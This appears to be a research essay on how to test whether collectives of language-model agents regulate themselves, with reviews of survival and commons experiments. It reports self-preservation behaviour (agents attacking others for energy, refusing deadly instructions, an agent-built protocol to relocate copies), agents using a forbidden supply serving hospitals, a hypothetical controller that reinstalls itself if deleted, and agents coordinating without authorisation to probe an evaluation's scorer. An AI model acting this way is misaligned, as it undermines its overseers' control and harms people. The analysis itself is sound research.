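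Survivorship bias is a less obvious source of error. An experimenter who looks only at the surviving copies may credit a response that made no difference. Suppose 100 copies go through a severe drain and the agents economise in 80 of them. If 24 of those 80 survive, and 6 of the other 20, the survival rate is 30 per cent with or without economising. Yet the agents economised in 24 of the 30 surviving copies, which could make economising look like the reason they survived. The experimenter therefore has to analyse every copy that started, including the ones that dissolved on the second day.

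The same thing can happen inside a single copy if each agent has its own balance. Suppose half the agents spend $1 an hour and half spend $2, and the heavier spenders run out of money and stop. Average spending per working agent falls from $1.50 to $1, although no agent has changed its behaviour. Tracking each agent's spending over time would reveal this.

The experimenter should score only what the agents do, not what they write about survival. To test whether the talk contributes anything, the experimenter can remove every mention of danger from the messages in some copies of the collective and leave the rest intact. If the agents in those copies correct the drain just as well, the talk made no difference.

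An adaptive collective can also fail the test if it was in a safe state with nothing to correct, or in a state from which it could not recover. In the second case, the experimenter can still score the purchases the agents made as the collective declined.

Another false negative arises when the agents have more than one source of information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that a system can have redundant sources, any one of which would be enough. Agents with shuffled balance reports might work out their true balances from invoices in the shared memory, and survive as well as they would with accurate reports. The experimenter should therefore shuffle every known source at once, and then restore them one at a time.

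The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect and on what the experimenter measures. If 80 per cent of copies survive with accurate reports and 60 per cent with shuffled ones, the experimenter needs about 80 copies in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If 70 per cent survive with shuffled reports instead, each group needs about 290.

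Measuring survival takes many copies because each one shows only whether it survived. Measuring the balance after a day takes far fewer. If the balance typically varies by $100 between copies, half a dozen copies in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a pool that falls to $340 from one that falls to $160. An experimenter limited to a few hundred runs should use the balance to compare responses at different distances from the limit, and save the long runs for comparing survival under accurate reports with survival under shuffled ones.

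## Separating the collective's own regulation from operator rules

Forty agents that detect a drain on their pool and cut their spending in time may still be following someone's instructions. Shuffling their balance reports can show that the cut depends on the balance, but not who or what made a low balance count as bad. To find that out, the experimenter has to list the possible causes of the correction and interfere with each one.

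### Where a correction can come from

Suppose the scouts stop researching speculative jobs whenever the pool falls below $300. The simplest explanation is an explicit rule, such as a line in their prompts that forbids speculative research below that amount. To check for one, the experimenter should read the prompts, the descriptions of the agents' tools and any files the company put in the shared memory.

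A prompted objective is harder to spot because it doesn't mention the behaviour. If the company tells the agents to run a profitable business, they may decide on their own to cut research in a lean week. The cut still serves the company's goal, so they would also make it if profits fell while the pool was full.

The scouts may also economise because of their training. Language models have learned from many accounts of families and firms that spent less when money was short, and they may do the same without instruction. This tendency isn't an operator rule, since the company running the agents didn't set it, but it isn't the collective's own either if the same agents would economise in any group.

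Some corrections happen without any agent deciding to make them. Hosting platforms commonly restart crashed programs and run fewer copies when demand drops. If a collective is back to 40 working agents an hour after an outage, the platform's restarts may account for the whole recovery.

Finally, the agents may have made the rule themselves. After a bad month, a curator might record that the group nearly ran out of credit because the scouts had researched too many speculative jobs. The scouts then start to treat $300 as a floor, the checkers tell newcomers about it, and someone raises the figure before a busy season. This is the best candidate for a norm of the collective's own, but a rule can persist without benefiting the collective. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama say that a single self-reinforcing habit is more like a parasite than a subject, and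 they look for norms in a web of interdependent habits. The $300 rule is a parasite in this sense if agents copy it only because earlier agents did.

These sources often act together. A company's objective may lead the agents to write a rule, and their training may supply its wording.

### Removing, reversing and misinforming the rule

The experimenter can remove the operator's rule, make it conflict with the collective's continuation, falsify the gauge readings it depends on, or move the viability limit while leaving the rule unchanged. The table lists the results to expect if the behavior comes only from the rule or only from the collective's own regulation.

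| Source | Remove it | Set it against continuation | Falsify the gauge | Move the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rule | Correction stops | Agents follow it towards dissolution | Correction follows the false figure | No correction until the old trigger |
| Prompted objective | Correction stops | Agents pursue the objective at the collective's expense | Correction follows the false figure until results contradict it | Correction only if the objective suffers |
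| Disposition from training | Only a change of model removes it | Result varies with model and wording | Correction follows what the agents read | Correction if the danger resembles a familiar one |
| Platform mechanism | Correction stops | Mechanism runs regardless | False reports to the agents make no difference | No correction until the old trigger |
| Rule the agents keep up | Agents restore or replace it | Agents amend or abandon it | Agents eventually check the gauge and repair it | Agents revise the trigger, perhaps late |

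To remove an explicit rule, the experimenter deletes it from the prompts and repeats the drain with fresh copies of the group, because the original scouts may already have mentioned the $300 floor to a curator, which would keep the rule in the shared memory. Even then, the result can understate the rule's effect. If the agents' cuts save $7.50 an hour with the rule and $5 without it, the rule may have been responsible for more than the $2.50 difference, because the agents' trained caution may have made up for part of the lost saving once the rule was gone.

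If the agents wrote the rule, the experimenter deletes it from the shared memory and from their private notes, and watches whether they write it again. If they do, the rule may still come from the model rather than the group's experience, because any group running on the same model might write one. The experimenter can check this by running a new group that has never had a shortage. If the new group adopts a $300 floor on its first day, the older group's floor probably had little to do with its experience. Changing the model helps to isolate the effect of training, but models from different developers are trained on much of the same text, so finding the same behaviour in both would not rule training out.

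To set the rule against the collective's continuation, an experimenter could, for example, tell the scouts to research more speculative jobs as the balance falls. Agents that only carry out instructions will follow this one until the pool is empty. Agents that protect the collective might ignore it, or follow it while the checkers save the money elsewhere.

Breaking operator rules is not in itself evidence of an intrinsic norm. Agents can misread an instruction or follow a conflicting one in a customer's file. The company's prompts may also contradict each other. If they tell agents both to use up the research budget and to keep the balance above zero, the agents have to break one rule to obey the other. A group that ignores its spending limits and goes bankrupt has also broken the rules, but without protecting anything.

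A collective could regulate itself by an intrinsic norm while obeying all of its operators' rules. An employee who eats only in the lunch hour follows the employer's rule about when to eat, but still eats out of hunger. The test is whether departures from the rule vary with the danger. If the agents follow the reversed instruction with $2,000 in the pool, depart from it at $150, and follow it again once the experimenter guarantees their credit, then something other than the instruction is leading them to protect the pool. The cause could still be a disposition from training, since a change of wording can also change how groups of agents behave.

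Biologists have carried out the third intervention, falsifying the gauge, on bacteria. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) describe the results in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (chemotaxis is movement towards or away from chemicals). In 1969 Julius Adler showed that the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot metabolise and fails to approach some that it can. He concluded that its swimming depends on how chemicals excite its sensors, regardless of their effect on its metabolism. The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*, by contrast, ignores chemicals that resemble its attractants but are useless to it. If an experimenter blocks its metabolism of one attractant, it stops moving towards that one but continues to approach the others.

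For the forty agents, the equivalent is a report that the pool holds $900 when it holds $100. Agents with an explicit rule will keep spending, but a platform mechanism that reads the company's ledger will throttle them anyway. Agents that maintain their own rule will also overspend at first, but should eventually notice that invoices and failed calls don't match the report.

This test can't settle whether a collective has norms of its own. A false gauge misleads *E. coli*, a standard example of an organism with its own norms, so a collective that is misled by false reports may have them too. Detecting false reports isn't conclusive either, because the collective may simply be using a second gauge that an engineer installed. The result can also depend on the details of the experiment. Adler found that glycerol, which *E. coli* metabolises readily, did not attract it, but Egbert and colleagues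 report that a later group saw it swim towards glycerol at similar concentrations.

### Moving the limit while the rule stays fixed

An operator who knows roughly where a collective's limit is can write a rule that triggers just short of it. The rule looks exactly like a response to the limit until the limit moves and the rule still triggers at the old point.

In the illustrative population, agents lapse from the shared work at a rate $k_d$, which has so far been 1.0 a week. For any lapse rate, Barandiaran and Egbert give the lowest supply at which a population can sustain itself:

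$$F_{\text{crit}} = \frac{2}{k_f}\sqrt{\frac{2k_bk_d}{3}} = 2\sqrt{0.3\,k_d}$$

At a lapse rate of 1.0, the lowest supply that can sustain the population is 1.095, as before. Suppose the supply is 1.15, so the population settles at 50 agents, and the company has a rule to buy more compute whenever the supply falls below 1.1. The rule is sensible because it triggers just before the supply becomes too low to sustain the population.

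The experimenter now raises the lapse rate to 1.2 by taking agents off the shared work at random, so that they stay for a little under six days on average instead of seven. The critical supply rises to 1.2. At a supply of 1.15, a stable population would have to satisfy

$$0.075A^2 - 0.575A + 1.2 = 0$$

which has no solution, because $0.575^2$ is about 0.33 and $4 \times 0.075 \times 1.2$ is 0.36. The population therefore declines from every size. Starting from 50 agents, it falls to 30 in about a month and to 10 in seven and a half weeks. The company's rule never triggers, because the supply is still 1.15.

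Under the graded purchase, by contrast, the agents buy 0.01 extra units of compute for every working agent short of 55. At the original lapse rate and a basic supply of 1.15, they hold the population at 53 by buying about 0.02 units. When the lapse rate rises, the population starts to shrink, so they buy more. The population settles at 48, with purchases of 0.07 units and a total supply of 1.22, just above the new limit. The agents don't need to know the lapse rate, because they respond to the number of working agents, which the lapse rate affects.

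But the graded purchase would have failed if the experimenter had moved the limit further. At a lapse rate of 1.5, the critical supply is 1.34. The graded purchase would then be too small at every population size, and the population would die out. Promptly increasing the supply to 1.4 would have saved the 50 agents and let their number grow to 60, and their connection could have carried that supply. The experimenter should therefore move the limit by several amounts and in both directions, because a response that works after one change may depend on a formula that happens to suit that change.

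Changing the lapse rate can also produce a false positive. If agents leave their work more often, more jobs fail, income drops, and the credit balance may fall far enough to trigger an ordinary spending rule. The collective would then seem to have responded to its own condition when it had only crossed an existing threshold. The experimenter can prevent this by topping up the balance to its usual level during the run, or can at least check which thresholds the collective crossed.

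Survival alone is a poor guide to what a collective responds to. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found this with a similar model cell, which also bursts if it has too much $A$, a substance in its own metabolism. One version steered by food alone, always seeking a concentration of 1.12. When it had little $A$ and more food than that, it reduced its food and starved, although a brief increase would have saved it. Another version steered by its own level of $A$. It survived some of the states that killed the first, but sometimes kept increasing its food until it was too late to avoid bursting. Overall, it survived from fewer starting states than the version that steered by food alone.

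Egbert also tried a cell that responded to how fast $A$ was changing, which depends on both food and $A$. It survived from more starting states than either of the others, though sometimes only barely. The best version responded to that rate when $A$ was low and to food when $A$ was high. So a collective that responds to its own condition may do worse than one with a good operator rule. A change in the collective's response when the viability limit moves would be evidence of its own regulation.

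### Changing what an action does

The interventions so far don't change the effects of the response, because cutting research always saves credit. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if it found that its actions had different effects. A policy is whatever determines which action the system takes in each situation. A firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them, but a rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

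Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time:

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

If someone changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, going right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, and a mouse that has learned this will go left. The change has to last for many trials, because the mouse has no reason to behave differently until it has had a chance to discover the change.

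Kenton and colleagues then identify what the mouse wants for its own sake by cutting causal links. If the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting the cheese, it stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

An experimenter can do the same with the scouts. Suppose the company starts paying a flat daily fee for research, so that cutting it saves nothing. Scouts that follow a rule to cut research when the pool is below $300 will still cut it. If they were cutting research to protect the pool, they should stop after a few days and save money some other way. To find out why the agents protect the pool, the experimenter makes all their calls to the model free, so that the loop of work can continue without credit. If the agents still guard the balance, they are treating it as an end, as they would under an instruction to make money. If they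 stop, the balance mattered as a means, and the experimenter can then test what it was a means to.

The criterion also helps show which system is adapting. If a heater began to cool the room, the existing thermostat would carry on as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most systems trained by reward the same way, because what such a system has learned changes only when somebody retrains it. If the scouts correct the useless cut through the shared memory, the group has adapted by itself, but if they keep making it until an engineer rewrites their prompts, the adaptation belongs to the group and the company together.

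When a human and a robot assistant pursue exactly the same goal, the method assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It could therefore also count forty programs with the same prompted objective as one agent, even if none of them depended on the others. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the list includes the credit balance but not dissolution, the agents may appear to care about the balance for its own sake when they only care about it as a way to avoid dissolution.

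### A controller that passes every test

Suppose an engineer at the company writes a controller to pass these tests. The controller estimates the lapse rate every day, calculates the critical supply from the formula above, and keeps the actual supply five per cent higher. For lapse rates of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, it sets the supply at 1.15, 1.26 and 1.41, which is enough for a population of 50 in each case.

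It passes the other tests just as easily. It compares the reported balance with invoices, so a false report affects it only briefly. It gives the group's continuation priority over any later instruction, and if anybody deletes it, a backup copy reinstalls it. It also records what each purchase achieves and stops making those that don't help, so it meets the criterion of Kenton and colleagues.

The controller is an operator rule because someone at the company set it up, but the results look like those of a collective that regulates itself. Di Paolo warns that responses alone cannot settle whether a system is adaptive. The same is true here, so the experimenter has to look at how the controller relates to the collective it protects.

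One question is whether the collective follows the norm blindly, meaning that the processes that set the norm have no influence on its behaviour. The model cell of Barandiaran and Egbert does this, which works only because more food is always good for the cell. The company's original rule was blind too, because the lapse rate helped to set the limit but had no effect on when the rule triggered. Barandiaran and Egbert add that behaviour cannot be integrated with the norm if someone has imposed the limit from outside. If a script stops the agents at $50, they can respond to that limit, but it did not come from how they work together.

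The engineer's controller responds to the lapse rate, but if it runs on the company's server, the collective has no part in keeping it going. The controller would continue to calculate the critical supply even if every agent left.

The controller responds to the condition of a group that does not maintain it. The opposite is true of *E. coli* when it swims towards a useless chemical, because the bacterium maintains a swimming mechanism that can operate regardless of its condition. Egbert and colleagues point out that metabolism produces the sensors and flagella even where it has no moment-to-moment influence on swimming.

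### Whether a designed regulator can become the collective's own

The agents could close that gap by paying for the controller out of their pool, correcting its estimates and repairing it after software updates, until it would stop working without them. Philosophers disagree about whether the controller would then be the collective's own.

On one view, whether a standard belongs to a collective depends only on how the collective is organised now. Barandiaran and Rama argue that a part acquires a proper function because the rest of the system depends on its work. The heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, lungs and veins could not maintain themselves without this, and the heart in turn depends on them. The argument does not depend on where the part came from. Once the agents and the controller maintain each other, the controller's standard would therefore belong to the collective,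 even though an engineer wrote it.

Some researchers who want to build such systems also take this view. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) starts from two design principles of Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke. The first is that engineers should create the conditions in which a system generates and sustains its own identity, and the second is that the system should be adaptive in much the sense Di Paolo defined. Froese and Ziemke held that an artificial agent with both properties would have its own point of view, from which its actions could succeed or fail. On this approach, designers can create the conditions for a norm without dictating the norm.

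The opposing view is that a designed purpose remains the designer's. On this view, the company gave the controller its job, and the agents who maintain it are only preserving the company's purpose, just as people who repair a clock for a century don't make telling the time the clock's own purpose. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) draws a parallel distinction about meaning in language models, between the "aboutness" that a system has in itself and the kind that depends on users and their interpretations.

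*Interoceptive machine framework* describes a range of positions between these. Writers who tie autonomy to metabolic self-production tend to deny that current artificial systems can have it. More moderate writers may accept regulation based on viability as a step towards a "synthetic" autonomy.

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises another objection, that language models cannot evaluate their own outputs without a signal from outside. That may be true of a single builder, which relies on a checker to test whether its program works. But the checker belongs to the collective, so a signal from outside the builder can still come from inside the collective. Customers' payments come from outside the collective, as a bacterium's sugar comes from outside the cell.

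Bacterial chemotaxis is a good test of both views, because no bacterium designed its own way of swimming. Barandiaran and Egbert mention the usual assumption that natural selection tuned the bacterium's sensors, chemical pathways and flagella. If a regulator belonged to a system only when the system had designed it, a bacterium's search for food would not be its own.

Defenders of the derived view can reply that natural selection has no purposes, so the bacterium inherited a mechanism without inheriting anybody's aim, whereas the engineer wanted something from the controller. This is a fair difference, but it only explains why the bacterium's norm doesn't belong to anyone else. Nobody designed a rock either, and it has no norms. To explain why the norm belongs to the bacterium, we still need to refer to how the bacterium is organised.

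Suppose a laboratory built a molecule-for-molecule copy of a natural bacterium to clean up oil. The copy would starve in the same conditions and swim towards the same chemicals. The laboratory's purpose would add a standard that the copy could fail even while thriving, for instance by living on something other than oil. There seems to be no reason why that purpose should remove the norm that the natural bacterium has.

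Present organisation therefore seems the better guide, but it would include too much if one-way dependence were enough. The forty agents depend on the company's electricity supply, but that doesn't make the power station part of the collective. Barandiaran and Rama avoid this problem by requiring mutual dependence. The company's ability to switch the controller off also matters less than it seems, since a farmer's ability to slaughter a cow doesn't make the cow's hunger the farmer's.

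The experimenter can test whether the controller and the collective depend on each other. In some copies of the group, the company's engineers stop maintaining the controller, and the experimenter watches whether the agents keep it accurate through several changes of model. In other copies, the experimenter also stops the agents from maintaining it and checks whether it deteriorates. If the controller keeps working without upkeep, the collective doesn't sustain it. If it works only where the agents maintain it, and the loop of work fails without it, the controller has become part of the collective's organisation. Someone who thinks that designed purposes always derive from the designer could accept all these results and still call the norm the company's, so the experimenter should say in advance which view the conclusion relies on.

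## What experiments with language-model populations show

The experiments described here were mostly designed to find out whether AI agents cooperate, or what they do to each other and to people when resources run short. None was designed to test whether a collective has norms of its own. But each experiment put agents near some kind of limit and recorded their behaviour, so we can ask how much of the test it covered.

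### A reserve that ran dry

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a controlled drift towards a limit. Four AI agents each produce electricity by day. Each can store a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in a battery for the night, when it needs 10 kWh, including 3 kWh that it can switch off. That leaves each agent 2.75 kWh short every night, or 11 kWh for all four. They can draw the difference from a shared reserve that holds 60 kWh and starts half full.

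The reserve refills each day by

$$rS\left(1-\frac{S}{K}\right)$$

where $S$ is its level, $K$ its capacity and $r$ the refill rate. Refilling is fastest when the reserve is half full and stops when it is full or empty, so the agents can overdraw it much as a fleet can overfish a lake. Heavy use also wears down its capacity a little.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed only $r$ between the four main conditions, so that the group's demand was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the most that the reserve could replace in a day. Each run used four copies of one model and lasted 24 rounds, but the agents did not know the number of rounds. In the prompt, the researchers told each agent to maintain its own operational continuity and warned that heavy drawing would lower future capacity for everyone, including itself. They did not ask the agents to preserve the reserve, and the agents could not communicate.

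The main measure is the reserve gap, which is how far the reserve closed below half full, as a share of the half-full level, averaged over the run. A gap of 0 means the reserve never closed below half full. The table gives each model's average over ten runs.

| Demand relative to greatest refill | Greatest refill (kWh a day) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
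| 0.8 | 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

At a ratio of 1.2, the average reserve fell below the level at which it replenishes fastest between rounds 5 and 7. In 29 of the 30 runs, the agents then emptied it almost completely and did not restore it. They had to buy expensive power from the grid, nearly all of it in the second half of the run.

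Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues searched for the single policy that would give the group the best service over time if all four agents followed it. When they gave later rounds reasonable weight, that policy kept the reserve from ending below half full in all four conditions. The agents therefore started in a state from which they could have kept the reserve going, but failed to do so.

At a ratio of 1.2, a half-full reserve stops falling if each agent switches off about 0.5 kWh a night. The required saving rises to about 1 kWh per agent when the reserve is down to 15 kWh, and to about 2 kWh when it is down to 5 kWh. (These figures follow from the refill equation and ignore wear.) Since each agent could switch off 3 kWh, the reserve could recover as long as anything was left in it. The half-full level is therefore a warning mark rather than a viability limit, and the agents had many rounds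 to recover after crossing it.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what would happen if each agent looked after only its own service. If the agents weighted each round at 95 per cent of the one before, the reserve would last. At 90 per cent and a demand ratio of 1.2, it would run down, with a gap of 0.582. Grok's gap of 0.576 is close to this, and the other two models' gaps fall between the two calculated results. The researchers conclude that the populations behave like "impatient optimisers", but add that the experiment cannot show why.

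A simpler comparison is with hypothetical agents that ignore the reserve. Each stores its whole surplus, switches nothing off, and requests whatever it still lacks. Under the published rules, at a ratio of 1.2, these agents would bring the reserve below half full in round 5 and empty it in round 14, with a gap of about 0.58. Grok's agents emptied theirs in round 14.3 on average. At this level of scarcity, their record looks almost exactly like that of agents that ignored the reserve, so there is no correction to explain.

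GPT's agents took until about round 20 to empty the reserve and Gemini's until about round 17, so they must have slowed the drain somehow. At best this is the partial success that Di Paolo's definition allows, in which a system slows its decline without stopping it. It may also have been habit, since agents that switched off a little every night regardless of the reserve would have lasted longer too.

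Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the harshest condition with the models using more reasoning effort. Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, while GPT and Grok showed no clear change. Gemini's drop is the best candidate for a correction, but an experimenter would have to show some of its agents false readings to find out whether they were responding to the falling reserve.

At a ratio of 0.8, the refill would have kept the reserve above half full even if no agent had looked at it, so the zero gaps at that ratio are not evidence of regulation either.

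### Agents that cannot talk to one another

The experiment contains no collective that could pass or fail the test, because no agent depends on another's work. If one of the four agents disappeared, the others would be better off, because their joint demand would drop from 11 to 8.25 kWh, which the reserve can replace even in the harshest condition. As with the forty agents at a job queue, each agent depends on the resource, but these dependencies never form a loop.

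Nothing in the experiment can dissolve, either. When the reserve is empty, the agents get their electricity from the grid, and all four are still running in round 24. They can cross the reserve's limit, but doing so only makes their electricity more expensive.

Because the agents could not communicate, they lacked most of the ways to form a group. They could not agree on a ration or object when somebody exceeded it. They also received no history of earlier withdrawals, so they could not learn to adjust to one another. They could still have coordinated in silence, since all four saw the level of the reserve, and the calculation for self-interested agents shows that patient ones would have preserved it without communicating. But the experiment measured four separate responses to the same reading, so it does not show whether the same models would regulate themselves as a group if they had messages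 and a shared memory.

Earlier work gives some reason to think that communication helps. In GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), groups of language-model agents share a renewable resource, such as a fishery, and can discuss how to use it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that most groups failed to preserve the resource. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) describes communication as the main driver of the cooperation that did occur in GovSim.

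Newer models still do badly in the fishery when fish are scarce. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran groups of five agents on eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The fish left in the lake double by the next round, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round, and one that cannot cover this from its catch or savings drops out for good. In the easy version, the lake can supply 50 units a round and the group needs 35. In the harshest version, capacity shrinks until the lake can supply only 28, exactly enough for four agents.

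Some groups could only talk, while others could also write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under those that passed. The table shows the share of 40 runs in each condition that lasted all twelve rounds without any agent starving.

| Supply of fish | Talk only | Talk and laws |
|---|---|---|
| Ample | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough for five | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five | 0% | 2.5% |

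The improvement with ample fish is no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrects for making six comparisons. All the groups could talk, so the experiment does not show how much worse silent groups would have done. Talk and laws together were not enough when the supply ran short.

Mohammadi and Yavari's agents could talk too. Four of them had to survive 13 turns, and each turn used one unit of power. In the harshest version, each agent started with 10 units and needed 12.5. A shared battery held another 10, so all four could have survived by taking 2.5 each. The agents could also draw on a forbidden supply, which the prompt described as powering hospitals and homes. Across eleven models, the agents almost never gave each other power. Some models used the forbidden supply heavily, and among those that didn't use it, only about half the agents or fewer survived.

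Mohammadi and Yavari may go too far in taking the missing transfers as a sign that these models lack cooperative tendencies. Agents that divided the battery fairly would have cooperated without transferring anything, and a transfer required both agents to spend turns travelling to the same table. The prompt also stated that every turn spent talking used precious power, and a test of whether a group can organise itself should not discourage talking.

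Coordination alone does not show that a group protects anything of its own. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating coordinated on a large scale without authorisation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged in August that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. If so, they were working on a problem that the evaluation had set them, and keeping the group going had little to do with it.

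### Saving a member or saving the group

In some experiments, agents act to survive, but each protects itself rather than the collective. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid where both moving and staying still used energy. Their prompt set no goal of surviving, but it included the rules that an agent would die if its energy ran out and could kill other agents for their energy. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old.

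In the harshest trials, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy and no food anywhere. GPT-4o's agents attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and the two Gemini models in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy instead.

An attack of this kind benefits the attacker, which gains the victim's energy, but is disastrous for a population of two. The energy does not save the attacker, which still has no food. Both agents are in what Barandiaran and Egbert would call the futile region, where nothing they do can return them to safety. The trial can therefore show what an agent does when it is about to die, but not whether it can keep itself alive.

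Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models complied every time. When the route led through poison that the prompt described as deadly, compliance fell from 100 to 33.3 per cent for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. An agent that refused put its own survival above an instruction, but no group depended on the agent's return.

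The larger simulations are closer to a population, since up to 60 agents could gather food, share, attack and reproduce for 1,000 steps. But the limit of 60 was a quota the researchers had written into the prompt, so when GPT-4.1-mini's agents reached it and settled beside their food, they were responding to the researchers' rule.

Rehm's fishery is a better place to look for a conflict between member and group, because when the lake can feed only four agents, a group of five can save itself by removing one. Across all the versions with voting, 16.9 per cent of proposals were to exile a named agent, making this the second most common kind, but only 1.6 per cent of them passed. When there was too little fish for five, most of these proposals would have removed at least two agents at once. The agents they named voted for them 6 per cent of the time, and the agents who would have stayed did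 so only 18 per cent of the time.

So these groups could often formulate a remedy but seldom adopted it. When Rehm let the agents reason at greater length, 27.5 per cent of runs lasted without starvation, up from 2.5 per cent, and all eleven successful groups had removed members. Starting each group with a stock of 100 units also raised the figure to 27.5 per cent. Ten of the eleven groups that succeeded in this condition kept all five agents by sharing out the stock. This is a correction of a kind, but it depended on resources the researcher supplied.

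Timing also seems to matter. All seven groups whose first removal came in the first three rounds lasted without starvation, compared with one of the six whose first removal came at round 6 or later by Rehm's count. We would expect this if the change needed for recovery grows as a population declines. However, Rehm warns that groups organised enough to act early might have survived anyway.

Under Rehm's measure, a group succeeds if nobody starves, even if it has exiled most of its members. With longer reasoning, the groups that reached the end had at most about two agents left on average. One agent can fish well alone, so the survivors may have been one or two individuals with more fish each. Calling this the survival of a collective would first require evidence that the five agents had formed one.

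### How much a sentence can change

In these experiments, the experimenter's choice of words often has a large effect on the collective's behaviour. If a collective protects itself because of how it is organised, its behaviour should depend more on its own condition than on that wording.

Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence to their prompt, telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro carried on at 50 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's original attacks may have come from a genuine survival instinct rather than from strategic play. The result fits at least as well with the explanation that GPT-4o learned from human writing to continue a survival story differently from a game.

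The samples are also probably very small. Every rate in these trials is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and one of six with it. A difference at least that large would occur about 8 per cent of the time even if the sentence had no effect. The rate without the sentence is uncertain too, since five attacks in six trials are compatible with a true rate from about 36 per cent to nearly 100. These results justify repeating the experiment with more trials and current models, but they cannot support precise claims about any model's instincts.

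Rehm's evidence on wording is much stronger, because it comes from thousands of votes on a law that stayed the same. With no added note, agents accepted their own removal 4 per cent of the time when fish were plentiful and 34 per cent when there were too few. We would look for this kind of increase with danger in a response to a limit. But under scarcity, a note about duty to the community raised the figure to 91 per cent, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent. Each vote was also a single agent's answer to a description of the lake, so even the rise from 4 to 34 per cent is evidence about the individual members rather than the collective.

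The way a law was presented mattered almost as much. The same exile law passed 8.3 per cent of the time when the preview showed who would be exiled immediately, and 54.7 per cent when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no victim. Most voters described the removal in their own words, so they understood what the law would do. When a group's decisions depend this heavily on what the ballot shows, whoever designs the ballot partly regulates the group.

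### Alarms and allowances

Researchers can also do the sensing or correcting themselves. Mohammadi and Yavari's program adds a warning to an agent's prompt when its power falls below five units, so an agent that then hurries to the battery is responding to the researchers' warning. They also built a system that tells agents they feel guilty after using the forbidden supply. In the harshest version, it cut average use by agents running Qwen 2.5 72B from 31.3 times a run to 6.9. This regulation is effective, but the researchers set the standard and provided the means of detecting departures from it.

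*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to make agents keep themselves going, and it cites Di Paolo's 2005 paper as part of its inspiration. The experiment ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, with long-term memories, websites and social media accounts. Every model call came out of a budget, and an agent that exhausted its budget would count as dead. Masumori and colleagues say this makes persistence normative.

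It gives the agents a reason to spend less, but the operators set the limit, as they did with the script that stops every agent at $50. They also proved willing to relax it. No agent earned enough to live on before its starting balance ran out, so from early May the operators paid a basic income of $15 a day, and the agents never faced the consequence that was supposed to make their survival matter. The first money that an agent earned for itself was $5, when a stranger bought a book of essays by the agent called sami.

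One early problem shows how hard it is to tell whether the agents or the researchers made a correction. The program woke sami every five minutes, and most of its daily budget went on waking up and going back to sleep. This drift towards a limit stopped because the researchers lengthened the interval. The agents could not change the interval themselves until later. They did change other habits as money ran down, for example by posting less and writing more distinctive pieces, but none of this closed the gap between income and costs.

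Changes to the prompts cause a similar problem. The original software included instructions that agents had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. In late April the researchers removed these instructions and described the agents as artificial life living in the real world. Self-initiated activity then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate what emerged from what the new wording produced. In terms of the four interventions, they removed one operator rule and introduced a replacement at about the same time.

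The agents' joint projects are more promising. They warned one another about a fraudulent marketplace. They also built a scheme in which established agents vouch for one another's identity, and a protocol for moving an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere once the group agrees that its host computer has failed. Nobody gave the agents these institutions, so the institutions are the closest thing in any of these experiments to a rule that agents maintain for themselves.

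Yet the protocol rescues individual agents, and each of the six had its own means of support. Masumori and colleagues found distinct social roles: the others addressed sami most, while nyx stayed at the edge of the conversation. But they inferred these roles from mentions and replies, which show who talks to whom. To find out whether the six formed a collective, they would have had to suspend an agent or block a shared scheme and see whether the others' activities declined.

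### What the experiments leave undone

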